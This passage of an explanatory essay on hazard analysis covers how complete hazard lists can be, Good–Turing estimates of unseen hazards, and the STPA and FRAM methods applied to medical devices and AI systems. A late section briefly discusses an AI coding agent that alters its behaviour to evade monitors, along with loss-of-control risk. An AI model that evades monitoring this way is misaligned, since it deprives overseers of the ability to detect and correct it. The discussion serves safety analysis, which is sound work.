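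Manufacturers choose many of their controls by looking at scenarios, so it matters whether a list of scenarios can be complete. Evidence from hospitals indicates that such lists rarely are, even when the work is routine and the people making the list do that work every day.

### Different teams, different lists

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two groups analyse the same London service on the same day. The service is for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They come in every six to eight weeks for a blood test, and a pharmacist sets the next dose. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked with the same facilitators and from the same diagram of the service's steps.

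One group used a version of failure mode and effects analysis adapted for health care (HFMEA), which took six hours. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the steps asking what would happen if each went wrong. That took two hours. The researchers then compared the lists:

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on the list | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
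| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The matches differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had left whole.)

Some of the missing items were serious. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The SWIFT list fully matched none of the 12 and had nothing for seven of them, including writing down the wrong dose.

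Potts and colleagues also estimated how many risks both groups had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and sees how many of the next catch carry marks. The HFMEA group had found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list, counting partial matches as half. If it had also found 37% of all the risks in the service, the 72 risks it listed would imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a formula that corrects for small samples and estimated 190. The two lists together contain roughly 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group listed.

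This calculation assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Both groups followed a diagram that stopped at the edge of the service, and both largely missed problems communicating with patients' own doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a main source of danger. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood. These shared gaps make the estimate too low. On the other hand, the participants were new to these methods, nine of the ten thought the process needed more time, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately on which items matched. The figure of 190 is therefore very rough, but the table doesn't depend on it.

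Two lists can also disagree because one group has imagined things that never happen. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked for this by comparing lists with real incidents. Two hospital teams had separately used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body and seven were missed doses.

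Twenty-two reports are a small sample, and staff don't report everything. Still, neither team of experienced professionals had listed a missed dose, which is an ordinary event and was the most common type of incident in the reports.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a review of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, in which a facilitator drew up 34 failure modes and the clinical team removed two and added four. The small number of additions is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because the team started from the facilitator's list, and people who review a list tend to check what is on it rather than search for what is missing.

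All three studies looked at hospital procedures, in which many people can make mistakes. A pump manufacturer should list hazards more completely because it has decades of similar pumps to learn from, though ICU Medical's 2026 recall shows that manufacturers also miss some. A pump does the same few things every day, so once the manufacturer adds a missing hazard, the corrected list stays useful for years.

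### The unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for carmakers, assumes that the list of hazards has gaps. It covers hazards that arise even when none of a car's electronics is faulty. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The standard calls the system's poor recognition a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition. An engineer could study the camera for a long time without guessing which sign, at which angle, would make the car brake.

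The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about a scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*). Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one at a time and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios (often called "unknown and unsafe"), so they search for them, for example by randomly varying the speeds and distances in a simulated scenario, and use statistical testing to show that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. The manufacturer has to keep monitoring for more after the car goes on sale.

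The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not the amount of risk. A single unknown scenario that comes up at every motorway junction could matter more than a thousand that each come up once a decade. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk that remains. ("SOTIF" stands for the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of the standard.)

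Whether a search for hazards can succeed depends on how the risk is spread. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the danger comes from many kinds of event, each very rare. Finding enough of them might then cost too much, even if engineers had fixed every problem they knew about.

Two imaginary cars each do something dangerous once every 10,000 miles. Car A has ten kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. Car B has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Engineers drive each car a million miles and record about 100 dangerous events. In car A, they see each of the ten kinds about ten times, and if they fix them all, the car is safe. In car B, nearly all of the 100 events are of different kinds, so fixing every one removes only about 1%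 of the danger.

Even for car B, the search is limited to one task, driving, and a stated operational design domain. ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. If a developer excluded deliberate abuse from its analysis of a general chatbot, it would miss much of what its safety staff worry about.

### How much does a list miss?

Engineers can estimate how often they will meet a hazard they have not seen before by counting the hazards they have seen only once. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good's later work on it. If *N* is the number of cases examined and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that turned up exactly once, then

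probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> / *N*

Suppose a company's reviewers read 10,000 chatbot sessions and label each harmful one with a kind of hazard. They treat all the harmless sessions as one very common kind. If twelve kinds of hazard turn up exactly once, the chance that the next session contains a kind the reviewers have never seen is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. At 10 million sessions a day, about 12,000 would contain a hazard that is missing from the list.

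If a session picked at random from the 10,000 had arrived last, it would have been a surprise only if no other session was of the same kind, which is true of 12 sessions. If the next session resembles the earlier ones, its chance of being a surprise should also be about 12 in 10,000, which is why the formula works.

The engineers could use the formula to tell which of the two cars they had. In car A's log, almost no kind of dangerous event would appear only once, so the next event would almost certainly be of a kind already logged. In car B's log, nearly every event would be the only one of its kind, so the engineers could expect about 99% of future dangerous events to be of kinds they hadn't seen.

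Twelve is a small number, and by chance the reviewers could easily have found eight such kinds, or sixteen. The formula also doesn't estimate how many unseen kinds there are or how bad they are, so the 12,000 sessions might contain mildly rude replies or fatal drug combinations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which uses Good–Turing ideas to study gaps in the data behind machine-learning systems, defines a version that weights each situation by its consequences. That works for rare combinations of familiar factors, but people can't assign a weight to a hazard they haven't thought of.

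### What counts as the same kind?

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide hazards into kinds. Suppose two of the twelve are wrong doses for a child, one of ibuprofen and one of paracetamol. If the reviewers count these as one kind, they have seen that kind twice, and *n*<sub>1</sub> falls from 12 to 10. If they put every error they have found under "wrong advice", *n*<sub>1</sub> falls to zero and the formula implies that the list misses nothing, even though the chatbot is as dangerous as before.

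Pal and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. They took 1,533 five-second recordings from people wearing motion sensors and sorted them into 14 kinds by activity, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor raised the number of kinds to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Each time, more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With much finer sorting, about 95% of the data was in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code.

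This agreement seems more likely to reflect how finely Pal and colleagues sorted the data than to show, as they believe, that their method applies generally. Dividing 275 patients among enough diagnoses will leave very few patients in most of them. They also calculated these percentages directly from the recorded data, in which a situation that never occurred has a share of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the data covers the situations in it, and does not estimate how much is missing altogether.

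Good–Turing can still be useful. A company could fix its definitions before it starts counting, at the level of detail its engineers use to choose controls, and keep to them. The estimate would still depend on those definitions, but nobody could improve it by relabelling.

### When the draws stop being independent

The formula also assumes that each case is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Software testing gives some idea of how much this matters. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what makes it malfunction. He treated each type of program behaviour as a species and each input as an animal an ecologist has caught.

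AFL, the fuzzer he tested, violates the assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced something interesting. The estimates still held up fairly well over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs. But when Böhme used related methods to forecast how much of an image-processing library's code AFL would reach, one forecast was badly wrong. Ten minutes into the run, he predicted that AFL would reach 71.7% of the code by the 15-minute mark. It reached 83.3%, a jump he attributes to the way AFL adapts.

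Böhme stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Ecologists have the same problem with nets, which miss animals smaller than the mesh.

Böhme's programs at least stayed the same while he tested them, whereas a general AI product changes and people keep finding new uses for it. Suppose the 10,000 sessions come from the travel agent described earlier, at a time when it could draft emails but not send them. The company then lets it send them. The agent could not have emailed a confidential itinerary to the wrong client in any of those sessions. The formula still gives 0.12%, but that figure applies only to the version that couldn't send emails.

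New users have a similar effect. If a company tests a chatbot on its own staff and then opens it to schoolchildren, the children will bring hazards that had almost no chance of appearing in the staff tests. Even without new tools or new users, a task that nobody had tried can become common, as when somebody discovers that the chatbot can interpret a blood test and tells their friends.

Users also copy one another, so their sessions are not independent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, a group of users taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Microsoft should have anticipated the hazard, and they are probably right, because someone who imagined a malicious user could have listed it. But a sample of earlier, friendlier conversations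 would not have shown how common the problem was about to become.

Reviewers also have to recognise a hazard. If a chatbot recommends two medicines that are dangerous together and the reviewer doesn't know about the interaction, the reviewer will count the session as harmless. Many harms happen after the conversation ends, when the user acts on the advice.

Roads change too, but slowly enough for carmakers to keep up. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that under ISO 21448 a manufacturer may have to reconsider its risk evaluation when its assumptions, such as those about traffic regulations, no longer hold. An AI developer that followed the same rule would have to restart the count with each new model or tool. The count could still be useful between changes. If reviewers sample sessions every week and find fewer and fewer hazards seen only once, the list is probably becoming more complete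 for the current product. If they find no hazards at all, the formula gives zero, and they would do better to use the probability bounds that statisticians derive from failure-free testing.

### Catalogues of AI risks

Several groups have tried to list the hazards of general AI anyway. The largest list is the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of risks extracted from lists published by others. It held more than 700 risks at launch, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. By December 2025 it held more than 1,600 from 65 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) gives 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

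The growth does not prove that AI has become more than twice as dangerous, or even that researchers have discovered a thousand new hazards. Different frameworks describe many of the same risks, so the total rises whenever the staff add another framework. The categories are more informative. The repository sorts its risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
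- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The number of entries more than doubled, while the number of domains stayed at seven and subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. The list of categories therefore looks nearly complete, even though individual risks are still being added.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) took a more practical approach in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risk sources (roughly what ISO 14971 calls hazards) and measures for managing them. They designed it as a checklist for safety engineers and released it into the public domain so that people drafting standards could copy it. One entry describes the difficulty of filtering harmful or inaccurate material out of huge collections of web pages. Another describes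 people altering medical or other specialist data without the relevant knowledge. The measures include keeping careful records of how developers collected the data and using synthetic data, whose contents developers can control.

These entries are closer to a scenario list than the MIT domains are, because they identify causes that a developer could address. Most don't describe a particular user coming to a particular harm, which would be hard to do without knowing what each product was for. Gipiškis and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that no list derived from it should be assumed to be. They recommend using it alongside other tools, such as hiring experienced specialists, and describe safety engineering on new technology as "as much an art as it is a science".

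The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much shorter list. It covers systemic risks, which could spread widely and threaten public health or security, for example. It names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess all four and look for other systemic risks. They must also develop scenarios for each risk before applying the Code's rules on which risks are acceptable. The Code therefore supplies some of the categories but leaves the harder work of writing scenarios to the companies.

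Guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, also allows for gaps. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists broad factors that could lead to severe harm, including high-impact misuse, the manipulation of people and loss of control. It also includes a step for responding to a previously unknown risk once somebody identifies it. This step is sensible and resembles what ISO 14971 requires after a device goes on sale, but it works only if someone notices the risk while there is still time to respond.

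### Can broad categories close the list?

A defender of hazard lists could reply that this standard is too high, because a list can be complete without predicting every conversation. Its categories only need to be broad enough to cover every future accident.

The first half of this is probably true. It is hard to think of an AI harm that would not fit somewhere in MIT's seven domains. Broad categories also keep the list short. If analysts instead described each chatbot session by its task, topic, user, language and tool, with ten options for each, they would have 100,000 combinations to consider.

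But the antibiotic study shows a problem with this reply. Shebl and colleagues found that the teams' lists covered 13 of the 22 incidents. If the teams had written the single item "patient receives the wrong treatment", they would have covered all 22 and raised their score from 59% to 100%, but nobody on the wards would have had a new reason to check for missed doses.

The same thing happens with a chatbot that gives medical advice. "Wrong advice" covers each of these scenarios, but each one needs a different control:

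| Scenario | Control |
|---|---|
| The model invents a dose | Software checks every dose against a drug database |
| The user does not mention that she is pregnant | The chatbot asks before it recommends a medicine |
| The model follows a guideline that doctors have abandoned | The developer supplies the current guideline |
| The dose is right, but the user confuses milligrams with millilitres | The chatbot gives the dose in tablets or spoonfuls |

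A developer who had only the category might check doses, see the error rate fall, and conclude that the problem was under control. But the check would not protect the pregnant user if the dose was normal.

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, found that existing catalogues also give practitioners little or no help in working out which risks apply to a particular use. For example, an invented fact matters a great deal in a summary of search results but may not matter at all when brainstorming a novel. The researchers propose choosing the relevant risks according to what the model will do, who will use it and where its output will go. That would help the maker of the lung-cancer assistant, but the developer of a general chatbot lacks the information about its use that this method requires.

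Broad categories are still enough for some controls. "Air in the line" has at least four causes, but the pump's manufacturer can deal with all of them by fitting one bubble sensor, because all the air has to pass through the same short length of tube. Similarly, a $2,000 ceiling on the travel agent's payment card limits the loss whether the agent misreads a date, falls for a fake booking site or does something no analyst has imagined. A category is useful when everything in it has to pass through one point and a control there can detect what to stop.

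Wrong advice also passes through one point, the screen where the user reads it. But unlike a bubble in saline, a wrong answer can look just like a right one. To stop only the wrong answers, a filter would need more medical knowledge than the chatbot has and more information about the patient than the patient typed.

The Code's four risks differ in the same way. Very few people legitimately need detailed help with a biological weapon, so a developer can block a wide range of related requests without inconveniencing many users. It can't do that for harmful manipulation, because a message that persuades a frightened man to hand over his savings may use much the same words as one that persuades him to see a doctor.

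## Failure modes, and harm that occurs without a failure

Engineers fill much of a hazard list by working out how each part of a device could fail. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". Its examples include a valve that does not open and a software timeout that ends earlier than required. Its entry *failure* (2015) defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required".

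Before analysts can list a product's failure modes, they need a statement of what each part should do. A valve that stays shut, for example, has failed only if it was required to open. If the product harms someone while every part works as stated, the harm won't appear on the list.

### Failures with a rate and failures without one

Other safety standards share ISO 14971's distinction between random and systematic faults. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to other safety engineers, quotes the definitions from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times but at predictable rates. One valve may last a year and another twenty, but if 20 of a manufacturer's 1,000 test valves stick during a year of use, it can expect about 2% of similar valves to stick in a year of similar use.

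A systematic failure recurs until someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions, so replacing a failed pump with a new one of the same model does not prevent it. Engineers cannot accurately estimate how often it will happen because they cannot easily predict the events that trigger it.

Calculated failure rates for hardware can also be badly wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

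*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics can be used to judge software, which some engineers deny because IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic. A program that fails on a particular input will always fail on it, but the inputs may arrive by chance. Suppose a dose calculator is wrong for every patient who weighs less than 2 kg. In a hospital where one patient in 500 is that small, it fails for one patient in 500. In a neonatal ward, the same program would fail much more often. The failure rate depends on both the program and its patients, so the manufacturer has to measure it again when the patients change.

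Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Testers therefore have to ask it many times.

### Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques

Khlaaf argues that AI developers who adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees took them from the wrong field. Hardware engineers use these techniques on parts with known functions and measured failure rates, but nobody can state what any one of a neural network's millions or billions of weights is supposed to do. Khlaaf adds that a model's flaws are systematic and often emerge from the whole system, so analysts who examine one component at a time will miss them.

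Instead of relying on failure rates, software standards require engineers to design, check and test a program more rigorously the more dangerous its failure would be. Khlaaf thinks this only partly helps with machine learning, because it assumes that engineers determine what a system will do when they design it. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. She still recommends rigorous methods for the ordinary software around a model, where a numerical error can be just as dangerous.

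Her objection is convincing for the inside of a model but weaker for the model as a whole, since a manufacturer can measure how often a classifier is wrong on a given group of patients. Analysts can also apply FMEA to functions instead of parts, and could write "misses a tumour" in the table without knowing anything about the weights. They would have more trouble filling in the next column, which is for the cause.

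Khlaaf also objects that many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that to an engineer, a statement of what people want from a system is a requirement. Safety means that the system does not harm people, property or the environment, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended.

Leveson and Thomas describe a harmless case from the coast of Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and turned off the engines, the ferry's motion triggered the devices, which were working as designed. Customers couldn't drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

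Sensors in the legs of the Mars Polar Lander were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded, which was expected, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, use the lander as an example of a system that is "unsafe but not unreliable", as distinct from one that is unreliable but not unsafe, such as a pump with a burnt-out indicator light that nobody needs.

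Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications leave harms that nobody has explored, so developers need a separate risk assessment to look for them. A defender of alignment could object that alignment already includes safety, because a system with good values would want to avoid harming people. But better intentions would not have helped the rental company, which did not want to block a ferry and simply had not thought about ferries.

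### A valve, a tumour and a reassuring reply

The idea of a failure mode works well for a valve that sticks shut in an infusion pump. Its specification requires it to open when the controller signals it to, and it didn't. An analyst can trace the effect from the valve to the blocked line to the patient who gets no drug. The manufacturer can measure how often such valves stick, choose a better one, or add a sensor that detects the blockage.

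Now suppose a classifier looks for lung cancer on X-rays. No manufacturer could meet a specification to detect every tumour, so a realistic specification might require the classifier to detect 95% of the cancers in a test set. If it then misses 50 cancers out of 1,000, it has met the manufacturer's specification exactly, even though it failed for each of the 50 patients who received a wrong result.

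An engineer who inspects the classifier will find no broken part. Retraining it on more images like the missed one may help, but may also change its answers on other images. "Misses a tumour" is still a useful entry in the analysis, because the manufacturer can measure how often it happens and have a radiologist read the same X-rays. But that one entry covers many different mistakes, few of which have a cause that anyone can fix separately.

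The lung-cancer assistant that runs on a language model can cause harm with even less sign of failure. A doctor uploads the X-ray of a patient who has been coughing for two months and asks whether it shows anything suspicious. The assistant replies clearly and correctly that it sees no suspicious mass. Its last sentence adds that an X-ray cannot rule out lung cancer and that a persistent cough may justify a CT scan. The doctor has found the assistant right for months, so he or she reads only the first line and sends the patient home. Another hospital finds the tumour six months later.

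The manufacturer had specified that the assistant should describe X-rays accurately, mention their limits and write clearly. The reply did all three. The doctor made a mistake, but the reply's fluency and the assistant's good record made the mistake more likely, and the manufacturer had worked hard to achieve both.

After the event, the manufacturer could call the specification incomplete and add a requirement that doctors not rely too much on the assistant. Anyone can reclassify a harm as a failure this way. But the new requirement covers the doctor and the assistant together, so an analyst who examined the assistant function by function would have had no reason to write it beforehand. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about systems of several AIs, each of which might operate exactly as trained and still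 contribute to a hazard.

### STPA on the lung-cancer assistant

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for unsafe control actions in a whole system as well as for failed parts. They treat safety as keeping the system within certain limits, so an accident can result from a bad command, a missing command or a false belief, even if no component has broken. The method is meant to find problems like the doctor's over-reliance on the assistant.

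The analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent. For the lung-cancer assistant, these might be a patient's death or injury from late treatment, and injury from an unnecessary procedure.

Next they identify system-level hazards. In STPA, unlike in ISO 14971, a "hazard" is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard here is that a patient with signs of lung cancer goes home with no plan for further tests. The patient might return a week later anyway, but in the worst case the tumour grows fast and the patient trusts the doctor and does not return. "The model makes an error" would not qualify, because it is one possible cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list short, usually no more than seven to ten hazards. The analysts then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "a patient with signs of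 lung cancer must have a plan for further tests".

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The doctor controls the patient's care by ordering tests, making referrals and arranging follow-up. The doctor also sends requests to the assistant and receives its replies. The practice and the manufacturer are above the doctor in the diagram. The practice sets rules for using the assistant, and the manufacturer can change it. Each controller acts on a belief about the situation, and here the dangerous belief is that a clear X-ray means no cancer. The diagram can also show where information is missing. If the other hospital never reports the late diagnosis to the doctor, the doctor's trust in the assistant will keep growing.

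The analysts go through each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The doctor does not order a CT scan when a cough persists after a clear X-ray |
| Provided | The doctor orders a biopsy of a shadow that earlier X-rays show to be an old scar |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor orders the CT scan only after a second X-ray three months later |
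| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The doctor ends follow-up after one clear X-ray |

Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a safe one might not work. The doctor might not order the scan because the warning came at the end of the reply, or because the patient had mentioned coughing blood to a nurse who did not record it. Or the hospital might lose the request after the doctor orders the scan. The manufacturer could put the warning first and have the assistant ask about coughing blood. The lost request needs a different remedy, such as software that alerts the practice when no result arrives.

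*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) reports an analysis of this kind, which identified five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the system gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case, and the clinician misreads it. An analyst looking for faults in the system would probably have missed this scenario.

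Their first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the AI. Under the handbook's rules this is a cause, not a hazard, because it describes only one component, the clinician. Treating over-reliance as the hazard limits the remedies to ways of adjusting the clinician's trust. If the hazard is instead a patient without a plan, the remedies also include a follow-up system that works however much the clinician trusts the AI.

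Hagiwara and colleagues focused on trust and proposed warning the clinician when different methods of explaining the AI's decision disagree. They tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything up to 0.4 counts as low. The warning would therefore appear on most images, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The case they chose to illustrate a worrying disagreement had an overlap of 0.363, nearly three times the average. No clinicians took part in the trial. The researchers used STPA to find a plausible way for patients to come to harm, but it could not show whether their remedy would work.

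Leveson and Thomas claim much more for the method, writing that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older techniques found and many others, at much lower cost. But both promote STPA, and the handbook does not cite the individual studies. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) describe STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why they tried to use a language model for part of the work.

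### Harm from ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) goes further in giving up the idea of failure. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that things go well and go wrong for much the same reasons. Instructions never fit the situation exactly, so people adjust what they do to the time, staff and information they have. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several combine to produce an outcome far larger than any of them would suggest. Hollnagel compares this to resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes make a structure swing violently.

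Analysts first list the functions an activity needs, such as "to examine an X-ray". They describe each function under six headings: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what resources it uses, what controls it and what time constraints apply. They then work out how much each function varies in practice, trace how variation in one could affect others, and recommend ways to monitor or manage that variation. They should describe work as people do it rather than as managers imagine it, so they need to watch people work or at least talk to them.

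Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, applied the method to infusions in a 20-bed intensive care unit in England. Their model had 38 functions. They found, for example, that in urgent cases nurses may give a drug on a doctor's spoken order, before anyone has written a prescription. The patient gets the drug sooner, but the nurse has less to check it against. They deliberately left out failure modes because they did not want to treat such variation as a fault. Banning spoken orders might prevent some errors but delay some urgent treatment.

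The same approach could explain a delayed diagnosis at the practice that uses the lung-cancer assistant. In a busy week, the doctor types two lines of notes instead of six, so the assistant writes a more generic reply. The receptionist's diary is full, so she books the follow-up three weeks later than usual, and the doctor accepts this because the reply was reassuring. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they make the patient wait much longer for a scan. The practice could reserve some early appointments, or the manufacturer could have the assistant ask more questions when the notes are short.

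### Trying the methods on an AI agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA, FRAM and a related method for early designs to an imaginary AI company whose staff use an agent to write code. They reconstructed the company from public documents.

They had considered the older techniques and set them aside. They argue that fault trees trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of a system gradually. HAZOP assumes that a process has well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and it doesn't deal with an adversary. FMEA covers the failures of single components and is less suited to risks that come from interactions between components.

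The results of the replacements also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same documents would produce different control structures and different sets of hazards. They did not test this, but the small overlap between the two lists for the London warfarin clinic makes it very plausible. They regard such variation as normal for qualitative methods, whose advantage is that others can inspect the judgements behind the results. They used language models to help generate their scenarios, and they describe the output as a set of candidates, not a complete list.

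Carlucci and colleagues had two difficulties specific to AI agents when they used FRAM. The method assumes that technology varies little and that most variation comes from people and organisations. They had to override this assumption because an AI agent can solve the same task differently each time. They also suggest that FRAM may need a new category for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology.

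The other difficulty, which is harder to repair, is that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that changed its behaviour to avoid its monitors would violate that assumption, and an analyst using FRAM would mistake the evasion for ordinary variation. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is close to one of their reasons for rejecting HAZOP. STPA handles such an agent better in principle, because its control structure does not assume that anyone obeys a command. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows a language-model agent to be one of the controllers, alongside people and programs, but analysts still have to think of the ways the agent might disobey.

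### What the analysts list instead

Neither method does away with lists. Analysts who use STPA list losses, hazards, control actions and scenarios. Hong and colleagues applied a version of it to a simple app that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the analysis. They found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Some were useful surprises, such as the app sending people to trails in dangerous conditions. But they also counted losses such as a lack of personalisation, so the totals reflect how widely they searched more than how dangerous the app is.

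Part of an STPA list can be complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", reasonably, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Hagiwara and colleagues had five control actions, so they had 20 combinations of action and type to check and could be sure of checking them all. But each combination can be unsafe in any number of circumstances, so there is no limit to the ways an analyst could finish "The doctor does not order a CT scan when...". The scenarios are also open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way of writing them, partly so that analysts can find the gaps.

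The part that analysts can complete is less informative for an agent. An agent with a command line might have only one control action, "run a command", which gives analysts four boxes to fill. Nearly everything dangerous the agent could do would go in the box for commands that are unsafe to give.

FRAM has the same problem, because analysts can model only the connections that somebody knows about. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* contrasts the spread of effects through tightly connected functions with "identifiable and enumerable cause-effect links". Hollnagel writes that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analysts start, because following each function's inputs and outputs leads them to the others. But if patients have begun asking a public chatbot whether they need their CT scan, no document at the practice will mention it. The analysts also have to choose which combinations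 to examine. The 38 functions in the infusion study form 703 pairs, and a harmful combination may involve more than two functions.

STPA does improve the top of the list. A short list of states to prevent can lead analysts to controls that work whatever the cause, like the spending ceiling on the travel agent's card. The practice's software could refuse to close the record of a patient with a persistent cough until the doctor has entered a date for further tests. That would protect the patient whether the doctor had trusted the assistant too much, the assistant had misread the X-ray or someone had uploaded the wrong image. It would work because the practice has a record of the cough and authority over what happens next. The developer of a general chatbot usually has neither. It can write "a user with signs of serious illness does not seek care" at the top of its list, but the user may never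 mention the cough, and decides alone whether to see a doctor.

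## Estimating probability without a record of past harm

Once a hazard is on the list, the manufacturer has to estimate how likely it is to hurt someone. For an infusion pump, much of the evidence comes from past problems with the pump, its parts or its predecessors. A new AI system has little such history, so its developer may have only a series of tests in which nothing bad happened.

### Where device makers get their numbers

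Parts suppliers measure failure rates. If a supplier finds that one bubble sensor in 1,000 fails in a year of use, the pump's manufacturer can use that figure directly in a fault tree. Complaints show how the whole pump performs in hospitals, but to calculate a rate, the manufacturer also needs to know how often hospitals use the pump. Thirty complaints about air in the line in 3 million uses suggest a rate of 1 in 100,000, or higher if nurses report only some of the events. Clinical studies mainly help estimate P2, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, because they record what happened to patients.

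Before a pump goes on sale, the best evidence about its risks is often the record of an older pump. ISO allows a manufacturer to start from the analysis of a similar device if it systematically evaluates what effects the differences could have. If the new pump has the same motor as the old one but new software, the old pump's record is good evidence only about the motor.

When data are scarce, the manufacturer can use a deliberately high estimate of the probability. If it cannot estimate the probability at all, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and judge the risk by criteria already set for such cases in its risk management plan.

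### Assuming that software will fail

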